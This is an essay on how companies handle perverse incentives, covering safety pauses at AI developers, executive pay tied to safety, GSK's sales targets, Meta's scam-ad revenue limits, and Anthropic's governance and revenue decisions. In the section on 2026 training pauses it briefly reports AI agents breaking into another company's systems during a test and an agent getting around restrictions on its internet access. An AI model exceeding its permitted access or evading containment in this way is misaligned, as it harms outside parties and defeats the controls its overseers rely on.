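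Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up the money makes it easier to believe that he was sincere. But his departure is weak evidence about Anthropic's incentives, because he could fear AI in general without having seen the company break a promise for profit.

Individual resignations also attract attention because they are dramatic. It would be more useful to know whether safety staff leave more often than other staff with similar pay and experience, and whether they give different reasons. A developer could publish both comparisons without identifying anyone.

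### A comparison of four companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks for a common pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight that has little effect on its decisions. Frimpong repeatedly read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence under five headings: the company's ethics structures, their authority, the competitive pressure on the company, how easily staff could raise concerns, and whether oversight kept its influence.

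All four companies had visible ethics commitments and review processes. But the people responsible for oversight often had only an advisory role, and Frimpong concludes that they lacked the authority to change major decisions when the company was in a hurry. Google spread responsibility across engineering, legal, policy, product and research teams, which made disputes harder to resolve.

Frimpong acknowledges that a single researcher did all the coding, from public sources and without interviews. The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong selected them partly because they had documented controversies, so the study was likely to find trouble. All of them also faced intense competition, and without a similar company under less pressure for comparison, the study can't show that competition caused the trouble.

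Some of the evidence also fits the conclusion poorly. The race that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't explain the best-known Google cases, the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the risk, so it is hard to see what a company could have done to count against the theory. The study is more useful as a list of things to check, such as whether an ethics team can delay a launch, than as a test of why oversight fails.

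### The pauses of 2026

Developers sometimes paused training in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it later shelved a planned release.

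These pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. Carrying on could also have been expensive, since another attack might have brought lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers. The pauses show that a developer can stop when the danger is visible, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a test result that only its own staff had seen.

Anthropic's next pause, on 30 November, is more informative. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this gave the company six more weeks to improve security and move technical staff to safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular safety risk,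 and that the company's setbacks in launching models had been costly.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this delay, because Anthropic had strong competitors and no clear evidence that all of them had catastrophic risk under control. A company can evidently pause after dropping its promise to do so, and making the promise doesn't guarantee a pause. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That is his own assessment, and Anthropic doesn't publish figures that would let outsiders check it.

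The same three explanations apply to Anthropic's pause on releasing its next AI model. An honest concern about safety fits Amodei's call in September for slower development. But the pause may also have served Anthropic's interests. Amodei announced it alongside proposals for laws that would slow his rivals as well, at a time when Anthropic's former allies in AI safety were criticising the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

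Because the share price rose, employees and founders with shares may have lost nothing from the pause, at least at first. The rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution, since many things can move a share price in a single day. The pause would be much better evidence of restraint if a rival released a stronger model in December and Anthropic still waited until it had finished its security work.

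## Correcting an incentive through pay, measures, authority and ownership

The usual remedies for a perverse incentive, from cheapest to most expensive, are to drop or soften a target, pair a target with a second measure, defer or recover pay, give someone with no stake in the outcome the authority to stop a release, change who controls the company, and leave the line of business. The cheap remedies are easy to adopt but are also easy to undo.

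### Dropping or softening a target

Dropping a target removes the reason to game it, but may also remove a reason to work hard. Managers can also bring the pressure back through rankings and performance reviews. Wells Fargo dropped its sales goals only after the scandal over unauthorised accounts. The British drug company GSK dropped its targets while its rivals kept theirs, so its experience is better evidence than Wells Fargo's of what dropping targets costs a company.

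In July 2010 GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK) said that from 2011 it would stop basing American sales representatives' bonuses on individual sales targets, which had depended on how many prescriptions doctors wrote. The new bonuses depended mainly on customer service, judged partly by customers, and on the performance of the wider business.

GSK was under legal pressure at the time. In July 2012 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion over conduct that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use American regulators had not approved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* calls pay based on territories' sales goals "one of the driving forces behind much of the conduct". A five-year agreement with the government then required GSK to keep those goals out of its American sales pay.

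In December 2013, GSK said it would drop individual sales targets in every country by early 2015 and that it planned to stop paying doctors to speak about its products by the start of 2016 (GSK, 2013). Five months earlier, Chinese police had accused its staff of bribing doctors, and a Chinese court later fined it 3 billion yuan, almost $500 million. *GSK reintroduce incentives for sales representatives* (Nasim, 2019) describes the end of sales bonuses as a response to a bribery scandal. The scandal may explain why GSK extended the policy worldwide, but the American programme was already two years old.

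### What GSK gained and why it turned back

GSK reported good results. In eyeforpharma's *How Do YOU Put Patient Needs at the Centre?*, a GSK vice president says that doctors who used to refuse visits from its representatives began to accept them. *GSK Creates a New Business Model with Innovative Marketing and Sales Practices* (Idle, 2016) reports that the company came first for trust and customer value in a survey of 4,000 American healthcare professionals. GSK's *Changing the Way We Do Business* adds that its drug sales rose 4% in 2016 and its vaccine sales 12%.

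A company can evidently grow without individual sales targets, but we can't tell from these figures how much it would have sold with them, or whether patients received more suitable drugs, which was the purpose of the change. Different countries adopted the system at different times from January 2014, so GSK could have compared prescriptions in countries that had switched with those in countries that hadn't. That would have been fairly strong evidence. GSK doesn't seem to have published such a comparison, and no independent study appears to have measured the effect on prescribing or misconduct.

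The pressure to sell continued after GSK removed the targets. *GlaxoSmithKline Updates U.S. Sales Incentive Program Amid Layoffs* (Terry, 2015) reports that the company paused parts of the American programme that spring after feedback from sales staff. Operating profit had recently fallen 37% over nine months. An internal memo told staff to concentrate on "driving performance" during the pause, when they would receive their target bonuses anyway.

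GSK began to reverse course in October 2018, when it again allowed some payments to experts who spoke about its new medicines. Hirschler reported for Reuters that other drug companies had not copied GSK's ban, which left it at a disadvantage. In a statement quoted by PMLive, GSK argued that doctors now understood its products less well, which was restricting patients' access to new medicines.

In May 2019, GSK announced that it would bring back individual sales targets for some representatives. It gave its reasons in a statement reprinted in Pharma's Almanac as *GSK Announces Changes to Their Sales Representative Incentive Program*. GSK said it was moving into cancer drugs and other specialist medicines, which need experienced representatives, and that its rivals were competing for the same people. It also said no other company had dropped individual targets as broadly as it had. The targets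 returned in July 2019 for specialist representatives in the United States, Britain and Canada. GSK expected about a fifth of its sales force worldwide to have them if it extended the change to other countries.

Other representatives kept group targets, but for smaller groups. If every manager had ten direct reports, the old targets would have covered about 100 representatives and the new ones about ten. An extra $1,000 in one representative's sales would have raised the group's average by $10 under the old system and $100 under the new one. Smaller groups strengthen the incentives to work and to mis-sell by the same proportion, so they are a compromise between encouraging work and discouraging mis-selling.

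GSK also kept some protections. Variable pay stayed at 25% of the total, with a cap, though specialists could now earn more of it. Staff had to meet training and conduct standards to receive any variable pay, and GSK promised to monitor sales data and make spot checks.

GSK gave no figures for how many representatives it had lost or failed to hire, so its main reason for the reversal is hard to check. Its agreement with the American government was also due to end in 2017, the same year GSK got a new chief executive. That agreement may have protected the reform while it was in force, though the move into cancer drugs was a real change in the business. A leader who drops a target while competitors keep theirs should expect similar trouble hiring, and should decide in advance how much to tolerate.

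### Paying executives for safety

A company can keep a target but pair it with a second measure and tie pay to that measure, so that an executive who neglects safety, for example, loses money. Microsoft and Boeing both did this in 2024, after public failures.

A US government review board investigated how a Chinese hacking group got into the email of senior American officials, and reported in April 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The next month, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security. From July, security alone would determine a third of the individual performance part of their annual bonuses. If that part made up 30% of the bonus, security would decide 10% of the bonus and a smaller fraction of total pay, because most of a senior executive's pay is in shares.

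Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year just ended. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, and the reduction was roughly 6% of what he would otherwise have received. The gesture may have affected his staff, but his shares gave him a much larger financial interest in growth.

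Microsoft says it put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on security. In July 2025, hackers still broke into hundreds of organisations through its SharePoint software, after Microsoft's first fix for a flaw proved incomplete. The break-ins don't prove that the pay change failed, since old software can contain faults that predate any bonus. Microsoft also made many other changes at the same time, so even a perfect record would not have shown that pay was the cause.

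Boeing changed its bonuses more drastically after a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of annual bonuses for managers, executives and other non-union staff, and operational goals had determined the other 25%. Under the new plan, safety and quality determined 60% of bonuses in the division that makes airliners. Elsewhere, financial results still determined 75%, and safety and quality determined the rest.

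In October 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing raise production of the 737 from 38 aircraft a month to 42, presumably because it had seen some improvement. Nobody can tell from this how much the bonuses contributed, because the agency's inspectors had also been watching the factories closely, the production limit had removed much of the reason to hurry, and Boeing had a new chief executive.

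No company that trains the most capable AI models is publicly known to tie executives' or employees' pay to AI safety, though some may do so privately. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, comes closest, but its pay policy covers cybersecurity. An outsider judging a developer's pay plan should ask for the measure, its share of total pay and an example of someone who lost money because of it.

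### How a safety bonus can backfire

Safety bonuses also reward proxy measures, which may leave out the worst risk. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company later told shareholders that it had achieved an "exemplary statistical safety record" that year, and paid its executives safety bonuses. The bonus formula relied largely on the rate of recorded injuries, which can fall while the risk of a rare disaster rises. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

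An AI developer might pay each member of a team $20,000 for a year without a serious safety incident. An engineer who discovers in December that a model has been leaking customers' data could report it and cost herself and all her colleagues the bonus, or decide that the leak was minor. If the company instead paid for each problem found, staff could report one problem as five. Boards can reduce both kinds of gaming by paying for steps that outsiders can check, such as finishing a security project, although completing those steps may matter less than reducing the risk itself.

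Money can also weaken people's sense of duty. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Parents who collected their children late kept a teacher waiting. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

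Late arrivals at those six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice their earlier level. There was no such increase at the other four centres. After the six centres dropped the fine in week 17, parents there kept coming late at the higher rate.

Parents may have felt guilty about making a teacher wait, then come to see the extra time as a service they were paying for. Economists say the fine crowded out the moral motive. But Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, that parents hadn't known what the centres would do about lateness and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. The study was small, and a much larger fine would probably have reduced lateness.

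Either explanation is a reason to avoid small safety bonuses. If skipping a test costs a manager $5,000 of her safety bonus and earns her $20,000 for an early launch, she can work out how little her superiors value the test. If she once saw the test as a duty, she may now think she is allowed to trade it for money. *On the folly of hoping for A* warns that heavy reliance on incentive pay may be self-fulfilling, perhaps because people start to care only about money when their company treats them as if they do. A company should therefore make its most important safety rules conditions of employment, rather than tie them to bonuses, and use bonuses for goals that people can reasonably trade against each other.

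### Deferring and recovering pay

Deferral means paying a bonus years after the work, and a clawback lets a company recover money it has already paid. Both are useful when harm appears late. Suppose one in five cases of misconduct comes to light within a year and four in five within five years, and anyone caught loses the bonus. A dishonest employee would keep, on average, $40,000 of a $50,000 bonus deferred for one year, but only $10,000 if the company deferred it for five years.

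Deferring pay costs a company more than it seems to. People prefer money now, so they may demand a larger bonus, and rivals can attract them by paying sooner or by compensating them for the deferred pay they lose by leaving. Deferring pay in shares also adds to the incentive to delay bad news.

The clawback in GSK's 2012 settlement required the company to be able to recover annual bonuses and long-term awards from current and former senior executives if they or their subordinates committed significant misconduct. The part about subordinates matters most, because it gives an executive a financial reason to find out what her staff are doing. It could also give her a reason to prevent an investigation, so someone else should decide whether misconduct took place.

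American stock exchanges now require listed companies, including Anthropic, to recover executives' incentive pay when it was based on accounts that later proved wrong. An executive who released a dangerous model would not have to repay anything under these rules if the accounts were accurate. A company that also wants to recover pay over safety failures has to write that into its own contracts and specify what would trigger it.

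Most evidence on clawbacks comes from accounting research. Lilian Chan and three colleagues found in 2012 that companies had to correct their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. In 2015 they found that such companies had partly switched from accounting choices to business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach their profit targets. Because the companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, neither result is as reliable as an experiment. Still, the second is what the two-task model would predict when a company penalises only one way of reaching a target.

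Clawbacks work least well against rare disasters, because staff will probably never have to return the money. No company can recover enough from its staff to cover a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars, so for the largest risks it is better to change who makes the decision.

### Giving someone else the power to stop a release

A person who gains nothing from a release has less reason to explain away a bad test result. For this reason, drug trials often have an independent committee examine the results while the company running the trial can't see which patients are receiving the drug. The committee recommends stopping the trial if too many patients are being harmed.

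In December 2006, the committee monitoring safety in a trial of Pfizer's new heart drug, torcetrapib, found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. The difference had crossed a limit set before anyone saw the results. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the drug, but it ended the trial of about 15,000 patients on the day it learned that the committee recommended stopping. The decision was easier than most AI release decisions because deaths are easy to count and the two groups differed only in the drug they took.

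Reviewers sometimes can't stop what they are supposed to stop. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer could see the problem but had no authority over the division. In other companies, the reviewer has the authority but depends on the launch team for information, or owes her job to the person she would have to overrule. Reviewers without a stake in the release can also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a six-month delay.

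A good arrangement would give the reviewer direct access to the test results, a fixed term, pay unrelated to sales, and a deadline for giving written reasons. It would also let the board overrule her, but only in writing. The board could then correct an overcautious reviewer but couldn't later claim it had received no warning.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two outside directors: Novartis's chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Outside directors can ask questions that employees avoid, but they serve part-time, so the committee will probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators to notice problems first.

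### Changing who controls the company

A chief executive can abolish a committee or replace a reviewer, so some AI developers have tried to limit who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's arrangements are unusually complicated. It has been a public benefit corporation since its early days, which legally allows its directors to forgo some profit but gives them no financial reason to do so.

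In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They can now elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and their special shares give them no claim on the company's profits.

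Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic added two more special classes of shares. One consists of a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, which the seven founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The other class goes to other employees and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus.

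| Who | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Can't dismiss the chief executive directly |
| Founders | Decide the election of the other directors and most shareholder votes | Need the employees' votes to overrule the Trust |
| Other employees | Can overrule the Trust together with the founders | Their special shares vote only on limited matters |
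| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Can't outvote the founders |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Share in the profits | Much of their stock carries no vote |

The Trust has no direct power to stop a release or dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them, to get the board to act. This could take weeks, but executives may decide on a release in days. The Trust's influence therefore depends mostly on executives expecting it to act.

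The argument for this structure is that it protects careful decisions from impatient investors, because they can't replace the founders' preferred directors. The company warns in its filing that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure also divides power among seven people, rather than giving it to one person as some technology companies do.

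Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial incentive without removing it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If he honors the pledge, he would keep about $4 billion. A 5% fall in the share price would still cost him about $200 million and his chosen charities about $800 million.

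Giving employees votes for the shares they pledge is clever, because the votes go to people who no longer stand to gain personally from those shares. But the employees with the most shares to pledge can get the most votes. Employees who pledge also keep their salaries, their remaining shares and their loyalty to colleagues, so they are hardly neutral judges between the founders and the Trust.

Critics doubt that the Trust would resist the founders when it mattered. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, not one for AI safety, and he expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee because the Trust elects most of the board. The Standard notes that the company has used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is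 also a founder and the chief executive's sister.

Founder control also shuts out shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta, whose founder controls most of its votes, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta had for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Under Anthropic's structure, the company is therefore only as careful as its founders, at least until most of them leave and their special share lapses. The Trust would then become much more powerful.

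The structure allows Anthropic to sacrifice profit, but there is no public case of the Trust overruling executives about a release. A record of such a disagreement, even one the Trust lost, would be more informative than the list of its powers.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, a stronger formal power than Anthropic's Trust has. It also has a safety committee that can halt a release. The Foundation's board and the company's board have largely the same members, but the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's.

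The Foundation also had a 26% stake in the company after the change, then worth about $130 billion. The money is for charity, but directors who want to fund medical research still have a reason to want OpenAI's value to rise. Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent stake.

OpenAI has already shown that a formal power may have little effect in practice. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Some employees may have thought the board was wrong, since it had given very little explanation. But a board can't run an AI developer without its staff, and employees who own shares have a reason to side with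 whoever promises growth.

Anthropic's Trust would face the same difficulty if it tried to replace directors whom the employees supported. It would have a better chance of succeeding if it had already told both staff and executives what would cause it to act.

### Leaving the line of business

The most costly remedy is to give up the business that creates the incentive. The big accounting firms tried this around 2000, when regulators worried that auditors would be lenient with companies that also bought consulting from them. Ernst & Young sold its consulting business, KPMG floated its own as a separate company, and PwC sold its own to IBM for about $3.5 billion in 2002.

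All three firms later built new consulting businesses. The old conflict returned, but it was weaker because a 2002 American law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. As at GSK, the part of the reform that a law or legal agreement required lasted best.

Leaving a business can also move the incentive to another company instead of removing it, because a buyer may run the business less carefully and rivals may take the customers. Staying out of a business is usually easier than leaving it, because no employee's job or bonus depends on it yet. Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude gives up revenue it might have earned. To make the same promise, OpenAI would have to give up money it already receives and has included in its forecasts to investors.

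## What happened when companies gave up revenue

A company that leaves a line of business loses both the income and the incentive that came with it, but turning down one sale or delaying one product gives up income without removing the incentive. If a bank refuses a single bad loan, for example, its loan officers still earn commission on the next one. Ending commission on loans would remove that incentive.

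A company can turn down revenue once, or it can remove the incentive to pursue it. Companies tend to describe both as acts of principle, and both can do good. An outsider can tell them apart by asking whether staff would still gain by doing what the company objected to. If they would, the company will have to refuse again, perhaps in a year when it needs the money more.

### CVS stops selling cigarettes

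In February 2014 the American drugstore chain CVS Caremark, now CVS Health, announced that it would stop selling tobacco at its more than 7,600 shops by 1 October. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue (Felberbaum, 2014, *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*). That was only 1.6% of its total revenue, according to a Forbes article cited by PBS, but CVS expected annual earnings to fall by 17 cents a share, or about 4%, evidently because cigarettes were more profitable than most of what it sold.

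The chief executive, Larry Merlo, said selling tobacco was "inconsistent with our purpose" (Retail Customer Experience, 2014). CVS also had a commercial reason to stop. It ran walk-in clinics and managed prescription plans for employers and insurers, and Felberbaum reports that its leaders expected the decision to bring in more work with doctors and hospitals. A hospital trying to help its patients quit smoking might hesitate to work with a company that sells them cigarettes. CVS told investors its profit forecasts for the year and its five-year projections hadn't changed, according to Drug Store News.

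The decision also brought CVS favorable publicity. President Obama (2014), in *Statement on CVS Caremark Corporation's Decision Not To Sell Tobacco Products*, praised the company and its chief executive on the day of the announcement. That autumn CVS began offering employers a prescription plan that charged their staff up to $15 extra at pharmacies that sold tobacco, which gave CVS an advantage over rivals that still sold it.

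CVS's revenue rose 9.9% in 2014 to a record $139.4 billion. Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco* credits the pharmacy services business, whose revenue rose 22% in the last quarter, with making up the lost tobacco sales. But that business manages prescription plans and had never sold cigarettes, and expensive new drugs were raising revenue across the industry. In CVS's own shops, non-prescription sales fell. Dropping tobacco may have helped the company win some contracts, but its total revenue can't show how many.

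*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing*, a 2017 study by Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, tracked the purchases of American households. Those that had bought all their cigarettes at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes than those that had bought them elsewhere. For example, if 10% of the other households had stopped, about 14% of the CVS households would have. CVS had earlier estimated that total cigarette sales fell by 1%, or 95 million packs, over eight months in 13 states where it had a large share of the market.

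Researchers at CVS did this work, so the company had an interest in the result. A household that stops recording cigarette purchases may have started buying them somewhere the data don't cover. Still, the effect is plausible, because having to go to another shop gives someone trying to quit a little more time to reconsider. The small fall in total sales suggests that most smokers bought their cigarettes elsewhere.

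After October 2014, CVS shop managers could no longer meet sales targets by selling more cigarettes. But CVS still sold alcohol and sweets, so its shops continued to profit from some products that its clinics advised people to limit.

### Meta limits what it will lose to fight scams

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to decide how much revenue to give up to remove scam advertisements. Reuters obtained internal documents on the subject and first reported on them in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the coverage. In late 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. It earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements with clear signs of fraud.

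Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which put some of them off but also earned Meta more from those who stayed. Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

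In the first half of 2025, Meta didn't allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the highest legal risk. If Meta had lost all the revenue from each advertisement the team removed, the team could have removed less than 4% of those high-risk advertisements before reaching its limit.

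The team could probably have removed more than that, because Meta sells advertising space by auction and another advertiser would take the place of each scam ad. If the replacement paid 90% as much, Meta would lose $10 for every $100 of scam advertising it removed. The team could then have removed $1.35 billion of scam advertising within its allowance, still well under half of the total.

Some limit on enforcement is reasonable, because Meta's systems make mistakes and block honest advertisers. But the limit counted lost revenue the same way whether it came from fraudsters or honest businesses. Meta could have protected honest businesses by limiting only the revenue lost from wrongly blocking them.

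Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, too little to deter it. Staff wrote in November 2024 that revenue from the riskiest advertisements would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. Fortune (2025) reports that when enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams wouldn't object "given the revenue impact".

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests what a serious effort would have cost. These advertisers spent over $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that came from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to the documents, Meta then asked the team to pause its work after "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive), and later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Keeping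 the share at 9% instead of 19% would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year, minus what other advertisers would have paid for the space.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that the China team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts. Users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% over 18 months, he said.

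Stone is right that Reuters saw only some of the documents, and others might make Meta look better. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from banned advertisements from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. But a manager had written to staff about "specific revenue guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 0.15% was only a projection.

Meta was willing to give up a little revenue to reduce harm, but it still profited from the scams it missed. If it had given away everything it earned from ads it later judged fraudulent, perhaps to the victims, its growth teams would have gained nothing by keeping a fraudster as a customer.

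### Anthropic keeps advertisements out of Claude

In February 2026, the month OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised not to show any in Claude. Its post *Claude is a space to think* explains the decision almost entirely in terms of incentives. If a user mentions having trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisements has no reason to do anything but explore the causes, whereas advertising would also give it a reason to look for something to sell.

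Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company an incentive to prolong conversations. It adds that such incentives tend to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets, which is another reason to stay out of a business rather than plan to leave it later.

Anthropic hasn't said how much it expects to lose. OpenAI's advertising forecast for 2026 is about $2.80 per weekly user. If Claude had 50 million users worth the same amount, which is only a guess, Anthropic would be giving up about $140 million a year. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. Anthropic would give up much more if chatbot advertising grew as quickly as OpenAI has forecast.

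The promise was also useful marketing. Anthropic advertised it during the Super Bowl, in what PPC Land calls a direct attack on OpenAI's business model. Digiday treats the lack of ads in Claude as part of the company's pitch to customers, and reports that Anthropic's spending on advertising its own products rose from $33 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025.

Sam Altman replied that the Super Bowl campaign was "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run advertisements the way it depicted. He also accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people". Altman had an obvious interest in making this argument, but advertising can pay for free access. Anthropic accepts that its choice has tradeoffs and says it may consider cheaper subscriptions.

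Anthropic's promise has prevented an incentive from arising, so by the same test it belongs in the same category as CVS's decision. The promise is easier to reverse than that decision, though. Anthropic says only that it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

### Anthropic bars Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned by firms based in China or other places where Claude isn't available. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that governments there could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies' work with Claude could end up helping foreign militaries.

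Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the block would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that means $200 million to $300 million a year, it was about 4–7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives as $4.59 billion. That is several times the share of revenue that CVS gave up.

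The eventual cost may be larger, because the lost customers would probably have spent more as Claude improved. If they had kept the same share of Anthropic's revenue, they would have spent about $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some customers might have switched to cheaper Chinese models anyway. An Anthropic executive accepted that competitors would win some of the business, according to The Decoder.

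Anthropic also had something to gain from the ban. It said Chinese companies might train their own models on Claude's answers, so the ban helped protect it from future rivals. The ban was also consistent with Anthropic's campaign for strict American controls on exports of AI technology.

The ban is meant to prevent a particular harm and leaves Anthropic's incentives largely unchanged. Chinese firms have got around it by sending requests through accounts abroad, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic looks for signs of this, such as the time zone on a user's computer, and shuts down the accounts it finds. As with distillation, it earns usage fees from these customers until it catches them, so it has to pay investigators whose work reduces its sales.

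### Anthropic refuses two military uses

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first company developing the most capable AI models to put one on the government's classified networks. It refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" and that Anthropic again refused.

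Besides cancelling the contract, the government restricted the use of Claude elsewhere. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products and prohibited its contractors from using them in defence work. A contractor that used Claude for both military and civilian projects might well have dropped it altogether to avoid using it in defence work by mistake.

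Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). It reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. Other developers also train their models to refuse requests, so the ruling could make it riskier for them to turn down a government customer.

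Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

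In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) describes the restrictions as part of the same feud, but that doesn't establish that the military refusal caused them.

The contract was worth at most about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and less than 1% in the first nine months of 2026. The wider cost is unknown. Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its sales still grew very quickly, though they might have grown even faster without the dispute.

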